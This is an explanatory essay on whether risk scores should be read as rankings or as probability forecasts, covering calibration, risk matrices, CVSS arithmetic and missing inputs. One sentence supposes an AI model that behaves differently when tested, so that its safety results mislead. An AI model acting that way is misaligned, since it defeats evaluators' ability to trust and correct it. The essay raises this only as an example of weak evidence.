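# Whether risk scores should be read as rankings or as forecasts

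## What a risk score is and the two ways to read it

A risk score is a number or grade computed from several inputs to express how risky an item is. The item may be a patient, a borrower, a defendant, a software flaw or an AI model under safety evaluation. A score that combines many indicators, such as one that compares countries' readiness for an epidemic, is often called a risk index. In most scores a higher value means more risk, though in consumer credit scores it means less. There is less agreement about what else the value means.

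A risk score can be read as a ranking or as a forecast. A ranking puts items in order without indicating how far apart they are or how often the event will occur. A forecast states the probability of a defined event in a defined population within a defined period. *What is a risk score?*, a page from the American hospital system Intermountain Healthcare, treats the score as a forecast. It defines a risk score as a tool for determining how likely an event is, and one of its examples is a patient's return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

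Reading a risk score as a ranking requires different evidence from reading it as a forecast. A score can put items in nearly the right order even if its probabilities are ten times too high, and probabilities that are right on average can still fail to separate risky items from safe ones. How a score should be read therefore depends on which kind of evidence supports it. Someone who treats a ranking as a set of probabilities may spend money on a high-ranked item that carries little risk, or ignore the lowest-ranked item when every item is dangerous.

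### Ten water mains

In an invented example, a water company scores ten of its mains, the large pipes under the street, from 0 to 100 for the risk of a burst that cuts off supply. It bases the scores on the pipes' age, material, soil and record of leaks. Main A scores 92, B 85, C 78, D 70, E 61, F 55, G 43, H 36, I 24 and J 12. A manager could take four different claims from this list.

The weakest reading is an order, in which A is more likely to burst than B, B more likely than C, and so on down to J. If the mains are similar in length and importance and the company can afford to replace three, the order is enough to choose which three.

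A relative risk gives more information than a ranking. It is the event rate at one score divided by the event rate at a reference score, as in "mains like A burst six times as often as mains like J". The manager cannot get this by dividing 92 by 12, because nothing in the list shows that twice the score means twice the risk. A relative risk does not give the event rates themselves, since 60% against 10% is a sixfold difference and so is 6% against 1%. *Risk Predictions*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, makes this point about medicine. Patients want to know their actual chance of dying in the next five years, and hearing that it is half or twice someone else's does not tell them. The chapter concludes that clinical decisions should be based on the absolute risk.

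A risk score can also be a probability, such as "A has a 60% chance of bursting within the next twelve months." Only this kind of score is a forecast. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described the forecasting tournaments that he and Barbara Mellers ran with the US intelligence community. Entrants had to attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames so that someone could keep score. Vague words can't be scored this way. Tetlock reports that when people have to put a number on "could" or "might", their answers run from about 10% to about 85%. A grade of "high risk" with no number behind it can't be scored either, because no count of bursts could show it to be wrong.

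Finally, the manager may read the scores as a yes-or-no prediction that A will burst and J will not. People usually do this by choosing a cutoff and treating everything above it as certain to burst and everything below it as safe. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, that journalists in Italy similarly turn percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain".

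### One order, two forecasts

Suppose two engineers each convert the scores into probabilities of a burst within the next year.

| Main | Score | High forecast | Low forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 60% | 9% |
| B | 85 | 50% | 6% |
| C | 78 | 42% | 4% |
| D | 70 | 35% | 3% |
| E | 61 | 30% | 2.5% |
| F | 55 | 25% | 2% |
| G | 43 | 20% | 1.5% |
| H | 36 | 15% | 1% |
| I | 24 | 13% | 0.6% |
| J | 12 | 10% | 0.4% |

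Both columns of probabilities fall steadily from A to J, so sorting the mains by either forecast gives the same ranking as the scores. The ranking alone is not enough to recover either forecast, and the two forecasts differ a great deal. The probabilities add up to 3 expected bursts in the year in the high forecast and 0.3 in the low one. If the mains fail independently, the chance of a year without any burst is 2% under the high forecast and 73% under the low one. The ranking does not determine the relative risks either, since A is 6 times as likely to burst as J in the high forecast and 22.5 times as likely in the low one.

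In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) describe the scores that rank items as well as possible. Each such score equals *c*(*η*), where *η* is an item's true probability of the event and *c* is a strictly increasing function. For example, halving or squaring every probability leaves the order unchanged. Turning the ranking into a forecast therefore requires finding *c* from outcomes, because the order is the same for every *c*.

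For this step, Menon and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the probabilities closest to the observed outcomes, subject to the rule that they never fall as the score rises. It needs a good number of outcomes at every level of the score. If A were the only main with a score as high as 92, and it burst in the year the data came from, the method would give every future main scoring 92 or more a 100% chance of bursting.

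In an invented example from UCSF's chapter, three laboratories estimate the chance that cancer will return within five years in each of 300 patients. Two of them, Bleakhaus and PolyANA, sort the patients into the same high, middle and low thirds. Bleakhaus puts the risks at 50%, 35% and 20%, and PolyANA puts them at 25%, 10% and 5%. The cancer returns in 33 of the 100 patients in the high third, 17 in the middle and 11 in the low, so Bleakhaus's estimates are all too high and PolyANA's are all too low. The two still have the same AUC, a standard measure of how well a score ranks. The third laboratory, AgnoSIA, gives every patient 20%. Since 61 of the 300 relapse, its forecast is almost exactly right on average, but it doesn't help decide whom to treat first. It implies a ranking, as every forecast does, but all the patients are tied.

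### What a 30% chance leaves open

The high forecast gives main E a 30% chance of bursting within the year. If that figure is accurate, about 30 in every 100 mains like E will burst in that time, so it would be a mistake to classify E as "will not burst" because 30% is less than half. Treating the more probable outcome as certain also causes errors at the other end of the list. A manager who drew the line at a score of 50 would expect all six mains from A to F to fail, but their probabilities in the high forecast add up to only about 2.4 bursts.

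UCSF compares a prediction to a dial with a red sector and a needle that has yet to spin. The inputs to a score help to estimate the size of the red sector, but they do not determine where the needle will stop. If E bursts in March, the needle stopped in the red. That can happen with a sector of 5%, 30% or 80%, so a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

A burst at E is still evidence for the high forecast, because it is twelve times as probable under that forecast (30%) as under the low one (2.5%). Anyone undecided between the two engineers should therefore move some way towards the high forecast. But to find out whether 30% was right, the company would need the outcomes of many mains given a 30% forecast.

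People tend to judge a forecaster by a single outcome. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, gave 258 people a story about a financial adviser who had put the chance of a large rise in a stock at about 20% or about 70%, or had simply called the rise unlikely or likely. After learning what the stock did, participants rated the adviser's credibility at 6.97 on average when the more probable outcome happened and 3.92 when the less probable one did. Some of that drop may be annoyance, since in the story the bad call also left them poorer. But an adviser has made no mistake if the events they give a 20% chance happen one time in five, and one stock cannot show whether they do. Collins and Mandel point out that formal scoring rules grade forecasts by degree. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 40% chance scores better than one who gave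 it 10%, but neither was simply wrong.

### Base rate, reference group and horizon

Readers who don't know what a percentage refers to will supply their own answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that meaning, compared with between a third and a fifth of people in the European cities. The most common answer in those cities was that it will rain for 30% of the time, which would mean that rain tomorrow is certain. Street samples of one or two hundred people per city give only rough percentages, but the gap between New York and the other cities is large.

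Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

The reference group for a risk score is the population whose observed event rates someone uses to interpret the score. Main E belongs to several such groups: all the city's mains, its cast-iron mains, and its cast-iron mains in clay soil. Each may have a different burst rate. In an example from UCSF, people with HIV who start treatment with a CD4 count (a count of immune cells) below 500 might have a predicted ten-year mortality of 18%. A patient with a count of 40 belongs to that group, but also to the much smaller group with counts below 50, whose outlook is the worst. Even if 18% is exactly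 right for the wider group, it is far too low for that patient.

The horizon is the period within which the event must happen to count. Readers need to know it to interpret a risk figure, because a 30% chance within ten years is a much lower risk than a 30% chance within one year. If the yearly chance stays constant, 30% over ten years is about 3.5% a year.

The base rate is the share of a population in which the event occurs within the period, so it depends on the group and the period chosen. It can be used to check a forecast, because sound probabilities must average out to the base rate across the group. The high forecast averages 30% over the ten mains and the low forecast 3%. If the company's records showed that 3 in 100 comparable mains burst each year, that would be strong evidence against the high forecast, unless these ten were unusually likely to burst. It would not prove the low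 forecast right for each main, since a forecast of 3% for all ten would match the records equally well.

"Main E, 30%" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the reference group, the time horizon and the base rate for that group over that time. Intermountain Healthcare specifies the group by building separate scores for specific types of patients, such as heart transplant recipients or trauma patients arriving at the emergency department.

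### Severity and likelihood

So far the scores for the mains have concerned likelihood, which is how probable a burst is. Severity is how bad the burst would be. Suppose main A supplies 500 homes and main H supplies 2,000. Under the high forecast, A has a 60% chance of bursting and H has a 15% chance, so the expected number of homes cut off is 300 for each. A score based on expected loss would be the same for both mains. The company might want that for planning, but a reader who mistook the score for likelihood would think H was as likely to burst as A, when it is only a quarter as likely.

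Many real risk scores mix likelihood and severity. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, note that "risk" in research on communication generally means some combination of the two, and that colour-coded risk displays blend them on purpose. Readers then struggle to separate them. Joslyn and Savelli review a hurricane study by Ruginski and colleagues in which people who saw a widening cone of possible storm paths inferred that the damage would grow over time, although the cone showed only where the storm might go.

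Other scores take little account of likelihood. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades software flaws from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes CVSS as a qualitative measure of severity and states that it is not a measure of risk. A score of 9 does not mean that a flaw has a 90% chance of being exploited.

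### What a wrong reading costs

In UCSF's cancer example, the laboratories Bleakhaus and PolyANA both rank the patients' risk in the right order, and chemotherapy is worth giving when the risk of recurrence is above 25%. A doctor who trusted Bleakhaus's figures would treat the high and middle thirds, 200 patients, although only 17% of the middle third relapsed. If the treatment were milder and worth giving above 15%, a doctor who trusted PolyANA's figures would leave the middle third untreated, because PolyANA put their risk at 10%.

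A main's rank can mislead when no percentage is attached. Main J ranks last of the ten, and readers can easily take "lowest risk" to mean "safe". That is roughly right under the low forecast, where J has a 0.4% chance of bursting in the year. Under the high forecast, J's chance is 10%, or about 41% over five years if it stays constant. J is then slightly more likely to burst in the year than the top-ranked main, A, is under the low forecast (9%).

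## How scores are built and what arithmetic their scale allows

The water company in the example scored its mains on age, material, soil and record of leaks. Age is measured in years, but an engineer may only be able to rate the soil as mildly, moderately or severely corrosive. To get a single score, someone has to turn such ratings into numbers and combine them with a formula. The meaning of the result depends on the kind of scale the ratings form.

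In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. Each type in the table also allows the operations of the types above it.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Operations it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood types | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Counting cases, finding the most common value |
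| Ordinal | Low, middle and high income | Any change that keeps the order | Ranking, medians, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Differences, averages |
| Ratio | Money lost | Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios, such as "twice as much" |

The blood types and income bands come from lecture slides on security metrics from Colorado State University.

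A claim about a score has to remain true after every change that the score's scale allows. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratings such as low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the values has meaning. They can be coded with any numbers that rise from low to high, so the ratings don't support a conclusion that depends on which numbers were chosen.

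### Adding and multiplying ordinal codes

Suppose two items are each rated on two inputs. Item A is low on one and high on the other, and item B is medium on both. An analyst codes the ratings as numbers and adds them up.

| Codes for low, medium, high | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 1, 4, 5 | 6 | 8 | B |

All three sets of codes preserve the order of the ratings but give three different answers. Choosing between them means deciding whether the step from low to medium matters more than the step from medium to high, which the ratings don't show. The result also depends on the codes if we multiply them instead of adding them. With 1, 2 and 3, B leads 4 to 3, but with 1, 2 and 5, A leads 5 to 4.

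If one item is rated at least as high as another on both inputs and higher on one, it will score higher under any codes that keep the ratings in order. But if each item is higher on a different input, an analyst who can choose the codes for each input separately can always make either item score higher.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. The colour of each cell, usually green, yellow or red, shows how urgent a hazard is. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked when these colours agree with a numerical measure of risk, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. This multiplication is valid because both quantities have a true zero.

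Cox proposed three conditions for a matrix. Weak consistency requires every hazard in a red cell to carry more risk than every hazard in a green cell. Betweenness requires a hazard to pass through an intermediate colour when increases in both probability and severity move it from green to red, so that a tiny change cannot move it from one extreme to the other. Consistent colouring requires cells that cover similar levels of risk to have the same colour, as far as the grid allows.

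A matrix that meets these conditions can still rank hazards in the wrong order. For example, a three-by-three grid that divides probability, and losses of up to £100,000, into equal thirds meets all three conditions if the high/high cell is red, every cell with a low rating on either axis is green, and the other three cells are yellow. A hazard with a 35% chance of costing £35,000 is yellow because it is medium on both axes. A hazard with a 32% chance of costing £99,000 is green because its probability is low. But the expected loss is £12,250 for the yellow hazard and £31,680 for the green one, so a manager who dealt with yellow hazards first would start with the smaller risk. Weak consistency rules out such reversals only between red and green, so a yellow hazard can still have a smaller expected loss than a green one or a larger expected loss than a red one.

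The damage is worse when probability and severity pull in opposite directions. In one of Cox's examples the grid has only two bands on each side, split at the halfway point. Hazards that are high on both count as high risk, hazards that are low on both count as low risk, and the rest are medium. All the hazards lie on a line along which probability falls as the loss grows. With losses again running up to £100,000, three of them might look like this:

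| Probability | Loss | Rating in the matrix | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | £10,000 | Medium | £6,500 |
| 45% | £30,000 | Low | £13,500 |
| 15% | £60,000 | Medium | £9,000 |

Every medium hazard on this line has an expected loss below £12,500 and every low hazard has one above it, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who picked hazards at random. The line is artificial, but it resembles most workplaces, where small accidents are common and disasters are rare. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

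### The risk priority number

Engineers who look for ways a product could fail often give each failure three ratings from 1 to 10, for how severe it would be, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and usually work on the failures with the highest numbers first.

The scale is much coarser than its range suggests. The 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 distinct scores, and none of them lies between 900 and 1,000. Twenty-four combinations produce a score of 120. A brake failure with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection rating of 4 scores 120, and so does a rattling door panel with a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 5. The method therefore ranks a rare failure that could kill someone and a common one that annoys the driver as equally urgent.

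Multiplying ratings also makes sense only if an 8 means twice as much as a 4. A factory might give an occurrence rating of 4 to a fault in one of every 2,000 units and an 8 to a fault in one of every eight. The second fault is 250 times as frequent, but its higher rating only doubles the product. If the factory has those frequencies, it would do better to multiply them by the cost of each failure.

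### Building the CVSS base score

CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, combines more inputs with a more elaborate formula. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes it, and one of its special interest groups maintains it. Version 4.0 succeeded version 3 in November 2023, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, but the debate about the arithmetic concerns version 3.

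*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST report by Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), explains how the version 3 base score works. The base score describes a flaw in general, before anyone adjusts it for time or a particular organisation's systems. An analyst picks a category for each of eight inputs, and the system replaces each category with a code.

| Input | Categories and codes |
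|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker must be) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Action needed from a user | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Loss of integrity | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Loss of availability | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
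| Scope | Unchanged or changed |

Scope records whether an attack can spread beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. It has no code of its own, but it changes the formula and two of the codes for privileges. The inputs allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,592 combinations, which CVSS calls vectors. Because there are only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0, many dissimilar flaws must receive the same score.

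If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user action

Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope has changed, the formula includes a term raised to the 15th power.

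The most common vector in the US National Vulnerability Database describes a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, with no account and no help from a user, to take full control of a system. Its impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, and its exploitability score is about 3.89. The two add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

These constants came from fitting a formula to expert opinion, a method that *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) sums up as "Experts score and rank severity then create math to fit". In 2014 and 2015, members of the interest group described a set of real flaws as CVSS vectors and assigned each to one of five severity levels: low, medium-low, medium-high, high or critical. They also set a range of scores for each of four severity bands, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for high. The mathematicians they hired then looked for an equation that would put every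 flaw in a band that matched its level. Medium-low flaws could go in the low or medium band, and medium-high flaws in the medium or high band.

The mathematicians found no equation that fitted every flaw, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended band, which it called the acceptable deviation. The group also checked some vectors that the mathematicians had not used, but it did not publish the data needed to repeat the exercise.

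Because the codes came from a fit, small changes to them can alter the ranking. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of web servers, has a version 3 base score of 7.5. A flaw that gives full control of a computer to someone who already has an ordinary account on it scores 7.8. Changing the code for a local attack from 0.55 to 0.45 would keep it between the codes for physical and adjacent attacks, but would lower the local flaw's score to 7.4, below Heartbleed's. The categories alone don't determine which flaw is worse, because Heartbleed is easier to exploit and the local flaw does more damage. Manion's slides also give Heartbleed's base score under version 2 of CVSS, which was 5.0 because the categories and formula were different.

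### The objection to the arithmetic

Art Manion was a member of the CVSS interest group and a manager at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In the TechTarget interview *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he complained that the equations contain operations like "fastest + fastest", which make little sense. The categories for each input are ordinal, but the formula treats their numeric codes, such as 0.85 and 0.62, as amounts. The codes also determine how much loss of confidentiality makes up for an attack being harder to carry out, though the two are unrelated.

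The base formula weighs each kind of harm the same way for every user, even though users' priorities differ. Manion gives the example of a safety-critical system, whose operator would much rather have someone steal data than have the machine stop. The formula uses the same codes for confidentiality and availability, so a flaw that only leaks data and a flaw that only shuts the system down get the same score if their other inputs match.

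*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021), also from the Software Engineering Institute, adds that the maintainers had not justified the formula "either formally or empirically". It proposes replacing the arithmetic with a decision tree, which works as a lookup table. Each combination of categories leads directly to an action, so nobody has to decide what number "local" stands for. The tree has fewer inputs than CVSS, so people can write and check every row.

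One of their criticisms goes too far. The acceptable deviation measures only how far the worst-fitting flaw in the original set fell outside its intended band, but they take it to mean that each score is accurate to within half a point, and conclude that a flaw scoring 8.9 is "really 60% high and 40% critical". Mell and colleagues warn against reading the deviation as a margin of error around every score. Jonathan Spring is an author of both reports.

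### Comparing the formula with its experts

To address the complaint about missing evidence, Mell and colleagues asked 12 members of the interest group, all co-authors of the report, to compare 66 vectors. These were under 3% of all the vectors, but they covered 90% of the 73,446 flaws that had version 3.1 scores in the national database in January 2021.

A program showed each expert two vectors at a time and asked whether one was much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. The experts had instructions to use their own opinion and ignore the existing scores. They took 3.5 hours on average. One had answered everything backwards, and the researchers corrected the answers after checking with that person. Another finished in 43 minutes, repeated the exercise, and gave different answers on 28% of the pairs. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, and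 on 14.4% they ranked the vectors in opposite orders.

The researchers combined the answers by a vote in which a "more severe" and a "less severe" cancelled into an "equal". This sorted the vectors into 16 groups, ordered by severity. They then looked for scores that matched this order while staying as close as possible to the CVSS scores. The set chosen to keep the mean distance low had a mean of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.70. A slightly different set, chosen to keep the maximum low, had a maximum of 0.40. The CVSS score fell in the same severity band as the new score for 65 of the 66 vectors.

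The 0.13 is roughly how far the CVSS scores would have to move, on average, to agree with the experts' order. The experts gave no scores themselves. Where their order allowed a range of scores, the method picked the one nearest to CVSS. Three vectors with scores of 9.8, 9.7 and 9.6 could pass this test as easily as three with scores of 9.8, 6.0 and 2.0, as long as the experts had put them in that order. The method required a minimum gap only where the experts answered "much more severe".

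The result is therefore good evidence for the ranking of common flaws by severity, as judged by the people who maintain CVSS. It is weaker evidence about anyone else's opinion, and the other 2,430 vectors with a non-zero impact remain untested. The experts' order also gives little information about the size of the gaps. Mell and colleagues agree that this kind of arithmetic is invalid in most cases, and defend it only for users who want to rank flaws. Their defence does not cover a security team that averages its CVSS scores, or one that reports that its risk has halved because the total has.

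The comparison with experts also included no data on attacks. The 12 experts could have agreed perfectly with the formula and with each other even if attackers ignored every flaw at the top of the list. Only records of attacks can show whether attackers use the highest-scoring flaws, and Manion, citing studies of such records in his slides, calls patching by base score a bad investment. The comparison also did not check the formula's inputs, though a developer's post, *CVSS is dead to us*, describes a flaw in the file-transfer tool curl whose score fell from 9.1 to 3.4 after a complaint.

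Version 4.0 of CVSS replaced the elaborate equation of earlier versions with scores based on a ranking, which is closer to what its experts can supply. Its designers sorted the possible vectors into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them, and used the resulting order to build a table of scores, with adjustments for differences within a group. The scores still run from 0 to 10.

### Why crude sums often work

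Stevens's rules strictly exclude averages on the ordinal scales most psychologists use, but he observed that people who calculate them anyway often get useful results. Critics of ordinal arithmetic sometimes use it too. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) object that CVSS does invalid arithmetic on ordinal inputs, but their own model weights experts' estimates by the experts' ordinal ratings of their own expertise. They admit that this is also invalid and call it a practical compromise.

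The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the best argument for such compromises in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He studied weighted sums whose weights nobody had optimised. In the simplest kind, the analyst puts every input on a common scale, reverses the sign of any that are negatively related to the outcome, and adds them with equal weights.

In one example, Dawes compared several methods of predicting grades for 90 first-year graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois. The methods used ten facts about each student, including test scores, college grades and ratings by other students. He judged each method by the correlation between predicted and actual grades, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

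| Method | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Human judges, on average | 0.33 |
| Formulas fitted to the judges' own predictions | 0.50 |
| Random weights, all pointing the right way | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to past grades, tested on new students | 0.57 |

Equal weights did much better than the judges and slightly better than the fitted weights, which had picked up some of the noise in their data. The CVSS equation most resembles the formulas fitted to the judges. Those formulas did better than the judges themselves because a formula treats the same facts the same way each time. A judge may not, as the CVSS expert who repeated the exercise showed. This is a reason to prefer the CVSS equation to a single analyst's impression. But Mell and colleagues could check their equation only against opinions, whereas Dawes had grades to check his formulas against.

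Crude weights work because sums with different weights usually rank people in nearly the same order. Take two inputs on a common scale with a correlation of 0.5. If one analyst weights them equally and another counts the first double, their totals have a correlation of 0.98. Even if the inputs are unrelated, the totals have a correlation of 0.95. That falls to 0.57 when the inputs have a correlation of −0.9, because people who are high on one are then mostly low on the other, so their ranking depends more on the weights. Negative correlation also causes Cox's worst case for risk matrices. An organisation that wants to use a simple sum should therefore check whether its inputs tend to rise together. If they do, there is usually little point in debating the exact weights.

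Dawes's results show how well a sum tracks an outcome, but they do not support reading the sum as a probability. Halving every prediction or adding ten to each one leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose a college adds up ten yes-or-no warning signs for each student and finds that students with higher totals drop out more often. The totals give a useful ranking, but a total of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of dropping out. As with the water mains, the college needs a record of outcomes to turn the ranking into a forecast.

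## What missing and uncertain inputs do to a score

A formula such as the CVSS equation needs a value for every input, but some values are missing or doubtful. An input may be blank because the record is missing, as when a housing association loses a boiler's repair log. It may have a value based on weak evidence, such as a guess or an old report. Or the score may leave out a risk factor, so nobody looks for a value.

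Readers can see a blank input and allow for it. A value based on weak evidence is harder to spot because it looks the same as any other. A good safety test result, for example, is weak evidence about an AI model that behaves differently when tested. Omitted factors are the hardest to notice because they leave no blank. A boiler score with no input for water hardness looks complete for every boiler.

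Missing values can be misleading. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers. In its records, the mother's age at death is usually missing because she is still alive, so filling in a typical age would record many living mothers as dead. In a timed memory test, a time of 0 meant that the person had not finished, but a formula would have treated it as the fastest possible time. They also found nearly four million answers such as "do not know" stored as ordinary numbers, and changed them to blanks.

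### Three boilers

Suppose the housing association rates each boiler from 0 to 3 on age, corrosion and past faults, and adds up the ratings. Boiler A gets a 2 on each, so it scores 6. Boiler B gets a 2 for age and a 2 for corrosion, but its repair log is lost, so its score lies between 4 and 7. Boiler C gets a 1 for age and a 1 for corrosion and has no repair log, so its score lies between 2 and 5.

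The only certain comparison is that A is above C, because even the worst possible log would bring C to only 5. B could be above or below A. B is probably above C, but if B's log was clean and C's was as bad as possible, C would be ahead, 5 to 4. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs but not others. A is first or second, C is second or third, and B could be anywhere.

A partial order may be enough for a decision. If the association can replace two boilers, A is one of them regardless of the logs. To choose the other, it should look for B's log first, since a fault rating of 2 or 3 would definitely put B above C.

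The order of two scores can be certain even when their ranges overlap. If the missing rating were for water hardness and B and C were in the same building, the missing value would be the same for both, so B would score two points higher than C whatever that value was.

Even A's lead over C depends on how many points each rating is worth. If the worst fault record counted for 6 points instead of 3, C could score as much as 8.

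### Ranges of ranks in a country index

An index with dozens of inputs has the same problem, and its compilers also have to choose weights and a way of combining the inputs. Suppose country P scores 80 for research and 20 for infrastructure, and country Q scores 48 for both. With equal weights, P leads by 50 to 48. If infrastructure counts for 60%, Q leads by 48 to 44. Q also leads, by 48 to 40, if the compilers use a geometric average, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. This method penalises a country for being weak in one area. If P's 20 is an estimate and the true value could be as low as 10, Q may lead even with equal weights and an ordinary average.

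To see how much these choices matter, an analyst can vary them many times, recalculate the ranking each time and record each country's rank. The middle 90% of a country's ranks form its range.

Auditors do this for the *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. The index measures innovation, not risk, but its compilers combine indicators in the same way. It covers 139 economies and uses 78 indicators. According to the encyclopaedia article *Global Innovation Index*, an economy needed data on at least 35 indicators of the inputs to innovation and 15 of its outputs, spread across the main topics, to be included in 2025. An economy could therefore be included with up to 28 indicators missing.

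The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) varied the weights, the type of average and the estimates for missing data. Every published rank fell within its simulated 90% range. This is good evidence that no economy's rank depends on an unusual choice of method, but the ranks could still be imprecise, because a very wide range would also contain the published rank. If the economy in 20th place could be anywhere from 15th to 27th, its lead over the one in 24th means little. Counting how often one economy ranks above another across the simulations is a better way to compare the two, since their ranks may rise and fall together.

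The simulations varied how the 78 indicators were combined, so a narrow range of ranks also doesn't show that the indicators cover everything important about innovation.

### Six ways to handle a blank

People who need a single list usually fill in missing inputs or remove the items that lack them. Suppose that, among boilers with complete ratings, the share that break down within a year doubles with each point of the score, from 1% at a score of 2 to 32% at a score of 7. Suppose also that the fault rating is 0 for 40% of surviving logs, 1 for 30%, 2 for 20% and 3 for 10%, whatever the boiler's age and corrosion, so the average fault rating is 1.

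| Treatment | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop boilers with a blank | 16% | – | – | None |
| Enter zero | 16% | 4% | 1% | A, B, C |
| Assume the worst | 16% | 32% | 8% | B, A, C |
| Use the average rating | 16% | 8% | 2% | A, B, C |
| Multiple imputation | 16% | 10.4% | 2.6% | A, B, C |
| Model the missingness | 16% | 20% | 5% | B, A, C |

Dropping B and C avoids guesswork but leaves nothing to compare with A. In a large dataset, dropping people with missing values can also change the makeup of the sample. One genetic result was missing for 88,961 of the 500,410 people in the dementia study, so requiring it would have removed 18% of them. Kavaklı and Tek note that people excluded from an earlier dementia score because of missing values differed in age, sex and education from those who stayed. Probabilities based on the people who remain may therefore be wrong for everyone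 else.

Entering zero for a lost log gives B a 4% chance of breaking down, which is right only if B had no faults, and it rewards landlords who keep poor records. Assuming the worst puts B above A and gives it a 32% chance, although only one log in ten is that bad.

The average rating gives B a score of 5, which corresponds to an 8% chance of breakdown. This is too low if lost logs resemble surviving ones. The breakdown rate climbs faster than the score, so the few terrible logs add more risk than the many clean ones remove. Kavaklı and Tek explain that filling blanks with an average can also reveal which people had them, because a flexible machine-learning model can detect a value that appears unusually often.

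Multiple imputation fills the gap several times with plausible values and scores each version. B's score is 4, 5, 6 or 7 in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the versions. Averaging the breakdown rates for those scores across the versions gives 10.4%. The method also shows how uncertain the order is, since B scores higher than A in 10% of the versions and ties with it in 20%. But it usually assumes that boilers with lost logs are like other boilers with the same known ratings.

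Modelling the missingness avoids that assumption by treating the blank as information. Perhaps many boilers have no log because nobody has serviced them. The association might then find that 20% of boilers like B with no log broke down, compared with 5% of those like C. These figures come from actual breakdowns, so the association can use them as long as logs keep going missing for the same reasons. If a new contractor starts losing logs at random, a missing log will no longer indicate higher risk, and both the order and the probabilities may be wrong.

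Replacing a missing log with zero, the worst case or the average distorts the order of the scores when only some boilers lack a log. If every boiler lacked one, each of these methods would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged.

### How CVSS scores an unknown threat

CVSS version 4.0 uses the most severe value when an optional input is missing. One such input, exploit maturity, describes how far attackers have got with a flaw. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, classes a flaw as "attacked" if someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or if there is a toolkit that makes attacks easier, and as "proof-of-concept" if there is only public demonstration code. If an analyst leaves the input undefined, the calculation treats the flaw as attacked, according to the rule quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation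 for some scoring software. The specification from FIRST also uses the most severe value when information about an organisation's own systems is missing.

If nobody fills in exploit maturity, all flaws get the same assumption and the other inputs determine their order. The ranking becomes less fair when a team investigates some flaws and not others. Suppose two flaws match on every other input, and the team finds only demonstration code for one but never investigates the other. The uninvestigated flaw will score at least as high, because evidence about the threat can lower a score but never raise it above the default.

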